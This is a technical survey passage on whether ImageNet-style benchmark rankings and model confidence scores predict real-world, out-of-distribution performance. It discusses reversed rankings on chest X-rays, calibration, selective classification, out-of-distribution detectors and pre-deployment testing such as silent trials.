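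Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table shows how much results improved on each dataset for every extra 10 points of ImageNet accuracy, based on a line fitted to the models with accuracy above 70%. The metric differs between tasks, but all results are on a scale from 0 to 100.

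| Task | Improvement per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in wildlife camera images | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.0 |

The satellite task was too easy to separate the models, since every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on it. This does not explain the result for eye disease, where there was still room to improve. Making stronger changes to the colours and shapes of the training images raised the score by about 3 points, far more than using a better ImageNet model did.

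Other studies found that ImageNet rankings transfer well. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. When they trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a 2019 study in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image classification tasks.

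The type of image probably explains part of the disagreement. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets in that 2019 study came from the web, like ImageNet, while their own six did not. The range of models matters too, because ImageNot compares six designs that each marked a clear advance, while the slopes in the table come from models that were already fairly good.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), a newer test of 46 models on nine ecology tasks, found a similar result. It kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the model's output. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the ecology scores. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, matched DINOv2's ecology average but scored only 80.0% on ImageNet.

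Stevens estimates that when two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, the higher-scoring one is worse at ecology tasks about 30% of the time. This figure is approximate, partly because *BioBench* gives two different values for the rank correlation among these models, 0.42 and 0.55. Even so, a ranking that is right about 70% of the time is better than none. Among the best versions of each model family, SigLIP 2 came first on both ImageNet and the ecology tasks.

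### Finding images that reverse the ranking

A line fitted to average accuracy can also hide groups of images on which higher-scoring models do worse. The next table shows an invented example with three models and ten new images.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy | Six ordinary images | Four unusual images | All ten images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 right | 3 right | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 right | 2 right | 60% |
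| C | 90% | 6 right | 1 right | 70% |

Over all ten images, the benchmark ranks the models correctly. On the four unusual ones, it ranks them in reverse.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. In their largest example, models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The method then works as follows:

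1. It builds a table with a row for each model and a column for each new X-ray. A cell contains 1 if the model was right about that X-ray and 0 if it was wrong.
2. It records each model's accuracy on held-out images from the original four collections.
3. For any chosen set of columns, it calculates each model's accuracy on those X-rays alone.
4. It looks for the set of a given size S that makes the correlation between these two accuracies as low as possible.

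Checking every possible set would take far too long. The method instead gives each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²,

where the second term keeps the size of the set close to S, and λ controls how strictly.

Across all 71,433 X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000, it was −0.60, but an appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, so the exact strength is uncertain. For subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was close to −1.

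The size of such subsets varies greatly between datasets. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue patches, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue patches, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
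| Wildlife camera images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects and animals | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

### Was the negative result built in?

One objection is that a program designed to find a negative correlation will find one. With thousands of images to choose from, it could pick those on which the better models happened to make mistakes.

To test this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%. The negative correlation persisted in the last group, where it should have vanished if the program had only exploited chance patterns in the first. But the models in all three groups were trained on the same X-rays, and many had similar designs. When the researchers kept whole families of designs in separate groups, the strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion stayed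 the same.

Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not reverse the ranking. This comparison does little to answer the objection, because nobody searched the random subsets for one with a low correlation.

A more useful control tested whether the selected images were simply hard, using the X-rays that models most often got wrong. The 55,000 hardest X-rays also had a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty cannot explain the negative result at that size. Difficulty may explain part of the result in smaller subsets. The correlation fell to −0.44 among the 7,500 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 among the same number selected by OODSelect.

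A change in the proportion of normal X-rays did not cause the ranking to reverse, because 39% of the X-rays the program selected were normal, compared with 38% of the full set. Models differ in how readily they report an abnormality, and a model that reports abnormalities often will do well on abnormal X-rays and badly on normal ones. A subset with many more of one kind could therefore reverse the ranking even if no model relied on a shortcut.

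These checks make it unlikely that the result is a statistical accident. They don't show that the pattern would recur in new patients, because the researchers tested it on held-out models but not on held-out images. They also don't give hospitals a way to recognise the affected patients in advance. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference to identify those patients. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe the selected images in other datasets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

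The higher-scoring models were still better on average over the full set of X-rays. A hospital with the same mix of patients would therefore get the best average results by choosing the highest-scoring model, though some of its patients would get worse results. A hospital with a larger share of those patients might do better with a lower-scoring model.

### Multimodal models

The models in these studies mostly learned a fixed list of classes from one training set. Multimodal models, which accept both images and text, learn from much broader data and can often do tasks they weren't specifically trained on. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested multimodal models on their selected images, the correlations were positive again, at 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 0.62 for everyday objects. This fits the idea that the earlier models had picked up shortcuts from the same training images, but it does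 not prove that multimodal models avoid shortcuts, because they may have seen the public test images during training.

A line fitted to older models may not apply to these newer ones. Mania and Sra, as summarised by Teney and colleagues, explain the line partly by the rarity of cases where a weaker model classifies an image correctly and a stronger one does not. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that multimodal models do poorly on different ImageNet classes from conventional vision models. The ranking of the two types could therefore change if the new data contain more of the classes that one type does poorly on.

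*OODBench* (2026) directly measures the loss of accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on familiar data, 74.9% on a simple OOD set and 58.9% on a hard one, where guessing would score about 50%. Google's Gemini scored higher than GPT-4o on the simple set (77.3%) but lower on the hard one (57.0%). The gap on the hard set is small, and the two models were level on a larger hard set, so this is only weak evidence that their ranking changes.

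The wording of a prompt can affect a multimodal model's score more than the choice of model does. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score on familiar data fell from 86.7% to 70.8%, while Gemini's score on the hard set rose from 57.0% to 68.9%. A benchmark result for a multimodal model therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test.

For video, a second measurement may help distinguish models with similar scores. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how well the steps in a model's reasoning match what is visible in the video. In every pair of models whose accuracies were within one point, the model whose reasoning matched the video better lost 4% to 7% less accuracy on unfamiliar data. The study covers only eight models on three benchmarks, so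 the finding needs wider testing.

### When ranking by benchmark is reasonable

A benchmark ranking is most reliable when the new data resemble the benchmark and the candidate models learned from similar data. It is also more reliable if someone has already found a linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the new data for a similar change, such as the same satellite task in later years. Miller and colleagues argue that finding this relationship for one change makes it more likely to hold for similar changes. Pretraining can put models on different lines, as it did for the wildlife cameras, so using benchmark scores to compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch is riskier.

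The difference in scores also has to be large enough to predict which model is better. Suppose models follow the invented line above, but their OOD accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of one point. A model with a benchmark score of 91% would then have a higher OOD accuracy than one with 90% about 87% of the time. If the scores were 90.2% and 90%, the higher-scoring model would have the higher OOD accuracy only about 59% of the time.

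Where shortcuts are likely, as in medical images from a few hospitals, the ranking needs to be checked on data from where the model will be used. This doesn't require many images if the models differ as much as they did on Camelyon17. Accuracy measured on 100 independent images has a margin of error of at most about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish a model that scores 95% from one that performs at chance. The images should come from many patients and slides, because 100 patches from one slide would give much less information.

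Without such data, developers sometimes try to correct the benchmark by giving equal weight to groups of images with and without a suspected shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this on the Follicles dataset. The model with the best corrected score also did best on the test data when the researchers knew which images contained the shortcut. But when they relied on an automatic method to find those images, choosing a model by its corrected score was about as good as choosing at random.

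Miller and colleagues tested still images, so the linear trends they found don't directly support ranking action recognition models by benchmark score. In the experiments with missing frames, the skeleton model with the lowest score on complete clips came first after the researchers filled the gaps, which is a reason for caution. Many of the leading models on NTU RGB+D 60 score within two points of one another. A care home choosing between them would learn more from a small test with its own cameras than from their order on the leaderboard.

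## Does a model's confidence show when it is failing?

Any model will make some mistakes in use, on images that nobody has labelled. Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. If wrong answers usually have low scores, a system can withhold low-scoring answers or pass them to a person, even when its overall accuracy has dropped.

### How a model computes its confidence

A classifier calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 1:

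share of class j = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)],

where zⱼ is the logit of class j and K is the number of classes. Suppose the garden-camera model gives a picture a logit of 3 for fox, 1 for cat, and 0 for both badger and empty. The shares are 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%, so the model answers "fox" with a softmax confidence of 81%. The shares add up to 1 even if the picture shows a hedgehog, so one of the four labels can still get a large share.

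A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 600 answers have 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 400 have 60% confidence and 50% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

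Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every logit by a number T, which developers choose using held-out data. With T = 2, the confidence in "fox" falls from 81% to 55%, but the answer stays the same. An ensemble averages the class probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights, so confidence falls where the networks disagree. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by running one network several times with random parts switched off.

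Two other scores are not probabilities. The energy score is

−T × log[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

With T = 1, the energy is −3.2 for the fox picture. If all four logits were 3 lower, the softmax confidence would still be 81%, but the energy would rise to −0.2. The energy score therefore depends on the overall size of the logits, which tend to be larger for familiar images.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers from which it calculates the logits. If h is the list of features for an image, μ_c their average for class c in the training data, and Σ a matrix that describes how the features vary within classes, the distance is

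the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

A large distance means that the features are unlike those of every class in the training data.

### Answering only some of the images

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage, written κ, is the share of inputs it answers. Risk is its error rate on those answers:

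R(κ) = wrong answers among those accepted / number of answers accepted.

Lowering coverage reduces risk only if the model ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. If its accuracy on all inputs is a, then

- with perfect ranking, R(κ) = 1 − a/κ, or zero if κ is smaller than a, and
- with random ranking, R(κ) = 1 − a at every coverage.

A model that is 80% accurate overall could thus make no errors at 50% coverage, or it could still be wrong 20% of the time. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define the selective classification gap as the difference between a model's accuracy and the best possible accuracy at the same coverage.

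Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, because it barely changes how answers rank by confidence. With only two classes, it cannot change the ranking at all. Ensembles reduced the gap the most.

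### Foreign data and wrong answers

Confidence scores can be used to detect inputs from outside the training distribution or to detect the model's own mistakes. These tasks differ because a classifier trained on some breeds of ape may correctly label a breed it has never seen, and it may mislabel a familiar one. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers often say they want to detect mistakes but then test whether a score detects inputs from outside the training distribution.

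Confidence can show which setting a clip comes from without showing whether the model's answer is right. Suppose a model's confidence is always above 95% on laboratory clips and always below 95% on gym clips, but is unrelated to correctness within the gym clips. Confidence then detects gym clips perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but keeping the most confident half of the gym clips reduces the error rate no more than keeping a random half.

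Jaeger and colleagues compared how well methods from several research fields detect a model's mistakes, and plain softmax confidence did best overall. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that methods that beat softmax at detecting out-of-distribution data often did worse than it at selective classification when the inputs included such data.

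*VLA-Scope* (2026) measures both abilities for a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. Its detector distinguished changed conditions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.945. Predicting which runs under changed conditions would fail was harder, with an AUROC of 0.69 after 10 of the robot's actions and 0.85 after 60. The detector flagged every run with a changed camera, although 22.5% of those runs succeeded.

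### A skeleton model in the gym

Khanal and Zhou's *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* makes the strongest claim of this kind for action recognition. They trained a small transformer on skeleton data from NTU RGB+D 120, which was recorded in a laboratory. It scored 63.2% on the cross-subject test, well below the best published models. Without retraining it, they then tested it on Gym2D, a new dataset of 29,005 exercise clips in 99 categories from real gym videos, and on UCF101, which has 13,320 videos of 101 actions.

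Accuracy fell to 1.6% on Gym2D. On UCF101 it was about 1%, though the paper gives both 0.73% and 1.16%. Most of the scores still separated gym clips from laboratory clips well:

| Score | AUROC for detecting gym clips |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.981 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 |
| Softmax confidence after temperature scaling | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.811 |

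Yet when the model answered only the half of the gym clips it was most confident about, 98% to 99% of its answers were wrong. Khanal and Zhou conclude that a high AUROC does not make selective classification safe, and that standard confidence methods fail to reveal the loss of accuracy. The invented example shows that the first conclusion is correct, but their experiment is weak evidence for the second.

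It is unclear what counts as a correct answer. The model can output only the 120 labels in NTU RGB+D 120, which are mostly everyday actions, and the paper does not explain how the gym exercises or the UCF101 actions correspond to them. If no label fits a clip, every answer is wrong. Random guessing among 120 classes would score 0.8%, so both results are close to chance.

The UCF101 result may depend on very few classes. Khanal and Zhou report 96% accuracy on aerial actions. If a model had that accuracy on one class of average size and got every other clip wrong, its overall accuracy would be 0.95%. This could happen if the model gave the same answer to many different clips and that answer happened to count as correct for one class.

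The gym skeletons also differ from the laboratory ones in data format. The model takes three coordinates for each of 25 joints, or 75 numbers per frame. The gym skeletons have two coordinates for 17 joints, at most 34 numbers, and the researchers filled the rest with zeros. *Less is More* showed that filling gaps with zeros can by itself greatly lower a skeleton model's accuracy. The zeros also make detection easy, since a rule that checks whether all the depth values are zero would identify every gym clip. The high AUROCs therefore don't show that these scores can detect unfamiliar movement.

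### How much ranking could have helped

The model is only 1.6% accurate, so even if its confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the risk at 50% coverage would be 1 − 0.016/0.5 = 96.8%. Random ranking would give 98.4%. The reported 98.2% lies between these two values, but they are only 1.6 points apart, so a flat curve near 100% was inevitable. Coverage of about 1% would have been more informative, because perfect ranking would then give no errors.

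The next table makes the same comparison for the other results. The fine-tuned models had further training on clips from the dataset named.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Risk at 50% coverage, perfect ranking | Random ranking | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Gym2D | 1.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Ensemble, Gym2D | 0.68% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, Gym2D | 27.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 68.2% |
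| Fine-tuned model, UCF101 | 45.7% | 8.5% | 54.3% | 84.8% |

Developers of a deployed system would set a confidence threshold on familiar data, for example one that accepts 95% of the laboratory clips, so the system would not have to answer half of the gym clips. If the scores in both datasets followed bell curves of equal width, softmax confidence with an AUROC of 0.943 would reject about 72% of the gym clips, and the ensemble about 90%. With the ensemble, the system would still be useless in a gym, but it would give wrong answers on about 10% of the clips instead of 50%.

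The AUROC also fits poorly with the description of the model as blindly overconfident, since its confidence was usually lower on gym clips than on laboratory ones. Khanal and Zhou found better evidence of overconfidence when they shifted or removed joints in the laboratory clips. Accuracy fell steadily, while softmax confidence stayed above 90%. The people, actions and labels were the same, so a change of classes did not cause the drop.

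### The results after fine-tuning

Khanal and Zhou propose finetuned gating, which multiplies each of the network's features by a learned weight between 0 and 1. Despite the name, the gate does not accept or reject clips. They train these weights and the rest of the network on labelled gym clips. Training the weights alone did not improve accuracy.

Over several runs, the full training raised accuracy on Gym2D to 27.0%. The error rate on the half of its answers the model was most confident in (the risk at 50% coverage) fell to 68.2%. Random ranking would have given 73.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the model being right more often. Ranking by confidence achieved less than a fifth of the reduction from 73.0% that perfect ranking would have.

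Two other figures are hard to explain. A single run reached 37.3%, although the runs behind the 27.0% average had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. In that run, temperature scaling lowered the risk from 56.9% to 48.1%, a surprisingly large change for a method that barely alters the ranking.

On UCF101, the fine-tuned model's risk of 84.8% is much worse than if it had accepted clips at random. Its overall accuracy is 45.7%, so it must have been right on about 76% of the clips it rejected and only 15% of those it accepted. An operator would do better to keep the least confident half. The researchers don't explain this result, but it could be because the confidence score was used in the wrong direction.

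Their detection results are similarly puzzling. The table lists an AUROC of about 0.85 after fine-tuning, but according to a note, the raw value was about 0.15 and the models were still more confident on laboratory clips. If the score kept its original direction, 0.15 would instead mean that the models were more confident on the data they were last trained on. These inconsistencies need an explanation before anyone relies on the method for safety.

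### Confidence as images get worse

A better test keeps the classes the same, makes the images gradually worse, and leaves enough correct answers for ranking to matter. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, did this with 80 combinations of distortion and strength on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with stronger distortions. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild distortions, but its calibration error rose sharply on stronger ones. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Low calibration error on the ordinary test set did not usually mean low calibration error on the distorted images.

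Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found similar failures in newer models. They tested 16 image networks on four satellite and aerial classification datasets, with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths. They kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features.

On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. Under medium-strength cloud, it was 0.40 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for general-purpose networks. After temperature scaling, the figures were 0.403 and 0.25. Scaling could not help much because the researchers chose the temperature using clean images, as most developers would have to.

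Ensembles also helped less than in the 2019 study, and under the heaviest cloud they made one network's calibration worse. Each ensemble combined five simple classifiers that used the same features, so the classifiers probably shared more mistakes than fully separate networks would. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved overconfidence under severe cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images.

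Lehmann and colleagues measured ranking by the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the difference between a model's risk and the lowest possible risk, averaged over all levels of coverage. It is 0 for perfect ranking and −a × ln(a) for random ranking, where a is the accuracy, so the same value indicates different ranking quality at different accuracies. The last column below shows how far the models' excess area fell below the random-ranking value, as a share of that value. These shares are rough because they come from averages over all the networks and datasets.

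| Images | Accuracy | Excess area, models | Excess area, random ranking | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 74% |
| Strongest motion blur | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 58% |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 49% |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 29% |

Confidence therefore became a worse guide to mistakes as image quality fell, but it was still of some use. Lehmann and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, partly because the accuracy gained by rejecting the least confident 10% of images fell to zero. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because even a perfect ranking could have raised accuracy by only about 9 points on clean images and less than 2 under the heaviest cloud, for the same reason that the gym model's risk could hardly fall. The researchers recognise a related effect in their sensor-noise results, where the excess area shrank again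 once accuracy approached chance.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap between their models and perfect ranking widened as distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures grew stronger and when tissue images came from a new hospital. With video, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames.

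### Adding information that softmax leaves out

Softmax confidence reduces all of a network's features to a single number. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that in a network with 768 features, small changes to the features affect this number along only one direction of the feature space and leave it almost unchanged along the other 767. Other scores could use some of that lost information, but most feature-based detectors are worse than softmax at ranking mistakes, and much of what they measure, such as how well the classes separate, is already in the softmax score.

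Their method, CANARY, looks for what is left over:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most.
2. In the remaining directions, it measures how far a new image is from training images of the class that the model predicted.
3. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to the same scale and combines them, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

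Across 385 combinations of network and altered test data, the combined score ranked mistakes at least as well as softmax in 382. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as objects in unusual settings, and on networks where softmax ranked mistakes poorly. For two versions of one network, however, the average AUROC gains were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) also reports that combining logits with distance to the training data improves abstention on changed images.

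### What detectors of foreign data respond to

A gate that rejects unfamiliar inputs avoids the ranking problem if it can recognise them reliably. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's outputs are poorly suited to recognising such inputs. Softmax confidence measures how certain the model is about which of its labels to choose, and feature distances measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the image came from a different source.

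A network can learn to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlap with those for cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence can also be low for an ordinary ImageNet picture with two objects, because two labels fit it. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

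Larger models and more training data helped, but progress was slow on foreign images that resembled familiar ones. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images. In one experiment, it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes. A hospital or a driver may benefit more from correct answers on altered but familiar scenes than from warnings about them.

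Detectors also have trouble telling foreign images from distorted images of familiar classes. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), severely distorting the familiar images lowered the AUROC for detecting foreign ones from 0.80 to 0.57 with softmax confidence, and from 0.85 to 0.61 with the energy score. The distortions themselves are hard to detect too. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that standard detectors did poorly on small changes to the images and reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 on larger ones.

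Some published detectors score higher because developers fitted them to examples of foreign data. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested how much of the gain remains on foreign data from a new source. They first ran the usual check, fitting a detector to part of one foreign dataset and testing it on the rest. They then repeated the test with a detector fitted only to other foreign datasets.

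| Familiar data | Detector with no fitting | Fitted, same foreign dataset | Fitted, new foreign dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared with a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the unfitted one. The fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem, so fitting very little is safest. The scores in the gym study were not fitted to gym clips, but because of the zeros, it is likewise unclear whether a high AUROC reflects novelty or just the identity of the dataset.

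### What abstention can secure

Abstention can remove many of a model's mistakes when the model is still often right, but it helps less as the data become less familiar. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows this for models that find names in text. On familiar text, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% with the highest confidence. On somewhat different text, abstention lowered the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model answered few sentences. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error. Even a perfect confidence ranking could find only the 5% that were correct, so the remedy has to be better training data.

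No method can guarantee few errors on arbitrary new data while also answering every input. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, a 2025 theoretical paper, notes that error-free detection is impossible in general if familiar and foreign data overlap. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes how letting a model abstain makes some guarantees possible. It builds on a framework called PQ learning, in which a model can limit both its errors on new data and its rejections of familiar data, but may have to reject a large share of the new data.

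The threshold should depend on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as having a person check the image, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 95%. This rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. An overconfident model will pass the threshold too often, and the operator will not notice unless someone checks the accepted answers. For the same reason, average confidence can overestimate a model's accuracy after deployment.

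A gate also wrongly rejects some familiar inputs, and when foreign inputs are rare, these can make up most of its rejections. If 1 input in 100 is foreign, and a gate rejects 90% of foreign inputs and 5% of familiar ones, only about 15% of the inputs it rejects are foreign. A gate can also let through inputs that lead to failure. In *VLA-Scope*, the gate sent the changed cases it detected to a second model that predicted failure, but it missed 216 of the 1,400 changed cases. Those 216 received no risk score, and 45 of them later failed.

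The value of abstaining also depends on what happens when the model abstains. Khanal and Zhou assume that abstaining does no harm in a gym, where bad advice about a heavy lift could injure someone. If a fall detector abstains after a fall, the result is the same as if it had missed the fall. The detector could call for help whenever it abstains, but if it checks one clip a minute and abstains on 5% of them, it will call 72 times a day.

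## Which tests before deployment reveal the gap?

Testing finished models on data unlike their benchmarks revealed most of the failures described so far. Developers can do much of this testing before release. Some tests need only data that developers already have, while others need months of recording where the system will be used.

### Deciding what the test should represent

Developers should first write down the places, users, cameras and circumstances they intend the system for. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for interpreting field data on self-driving cars, which also works as a checklist for planning a test. It covers which outcome counts, how many opportunities that outcome had to occur, under what conditions, how the data were produced, and what the result is compared with. For a fall detector, "detects 80% of falls" might become "detects 80% of falls within a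 minute, among residents over 65 in single bedrooms, by day and night, compared with hourly checks by staff".

The developers then need two samples of test cases. The first is a random selection of hours from ordinary operation, with nothing removed. It will include long stretches when the room is empty and events that nobody thought to list, such as a visitor kneeling to look for an earring. Developers can use this sample to measure how often the system raises false alarms. It will contain few falls, so they need a second sample with as many falls as possible to measure sensitivity. They should report the two results separately.

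The falls in the second sample also need weights that match when falls happen in practice. Suppose a detector finds 90% of falls by day and 60% at night. A test with equal numbers of day and night falls gives a sensitivity of 75%. But *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, Nickels and colleagues, 2021) found that 65% of falls in the private rooms of people with dementia happened between 8 pm and 8 am. With those weights, the sensitivity is 71%.

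Empty scenes are easy to forget because most benchmarks have none. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (Ellis, 2026) includes a class for them even in a student exercise that otherwise only distinguishes cups from pens.

### Six tests, roughly in order of cost

| Test | What it reveals | What it can miss | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole people, cameras, sites and dates | Reliance on familiar people, rooms or periods | Anything the whole dataset shares, such as staged behaviour | The score for each split, beside the random-split score |
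| Second dataset | Reliance on one group's recording methods | Conditions absent from both datasets | The class mapping, and the score of a model trained on the second dataset |
| Graded degradation | The level of damage at which the model fails | Faults that nobody simulated | The score at every level, for each fault |
| Results by slice | Groups that do worse than average | Groups that nobody recorded | The number of cases and margin of error for every slice, including the worst |
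| External validation | Effects of other equipment, people and labelling | Problems with live data | Results for each site, with the model and threshold unchanged |
| Silent trial | Failures of the whole system on live data | How people respond to its output | Cases processed, delays, missed events and alarms per day |

Developers can find out what a model depends on by holding out people, rooms and cameras in separate splits. For example, if accuracy is 95% with a random split, 92% on new people and 70% in new rooms, the training data would need to cover more rooms rather than more people. Another split should hold out people, rooms and cameras together, since a deployed system is often used on new people in new rooms. Developers can also hold out dates by training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation tests hospital models on more recent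 patients and on patients from community hospitals before running them on live data, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

Before testing a model on a second dataset, developers should decide which classes match those in the first, which to merge and which have no counterpart. Merging classes can hide a dangerous error. Schneider and colleagues tested two general-purpose AI models on staged falls, with no special training for the task. On one dataset, the models labelled 95% to 97% of the fallen people as "lying", a separate class from "fallen". Merging the two classes would have counted these answers as correct, even though they would not have triggered an alarm in a care home.

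A model trained on the second dataset shows what score is achievable there. Schneider and colleagues provide a partial reference of this kind for real falls. Their model trained on one staged dataset had an F1 score of 52.3% for falls in the accident clips. One also trained on other staged datasets, synthetic videos and about a tenth of the accident clips scored 76.0%. Better training data can therefore raise the score by at least 23.7 points, so the difficulty of the clips cannot explain that part of the shortfall.

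In a graded degradation test, developers make the same test clips steadily worse, using faults expected in operation. If a camera network loses 5% of its frames on a normal day and 40% on a bad one, the test should cover both levels and go beyond them. Developers can then find the level at which the system fails and check how often that level occurs. They also need to vary the pattern of the damage, because one long gap did far more harm than scattered missing frames in the skeleton tests by Malzard and colleagues.

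Developers should choose slices in advance, because the worst of many slices will look bad partly by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 slices, and each slice has 50 test cases, the lowest score will typically be about 82%. Testing that slice again on new cases shows whether the weakness is real. But slices chosen in advance will miss groups that nobody has thought of, such as the X-rays that OODSelect found.

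External validation needs more than one site. The performance losses in the radiology review by Yu and colleagues varied so much that a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at another.

### Running silently on live data

In a silent trial, a finished system runs on live data in its intended setting, but the people making decisions do not see its output. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials on images of tissue samples. It notes that a model tested on stored data may depend on information not yet available when a live case arrives. A silent trial can also measure how many eligible cases the system finds, how often it fails to process one, and whether results arrive in time to be useful.

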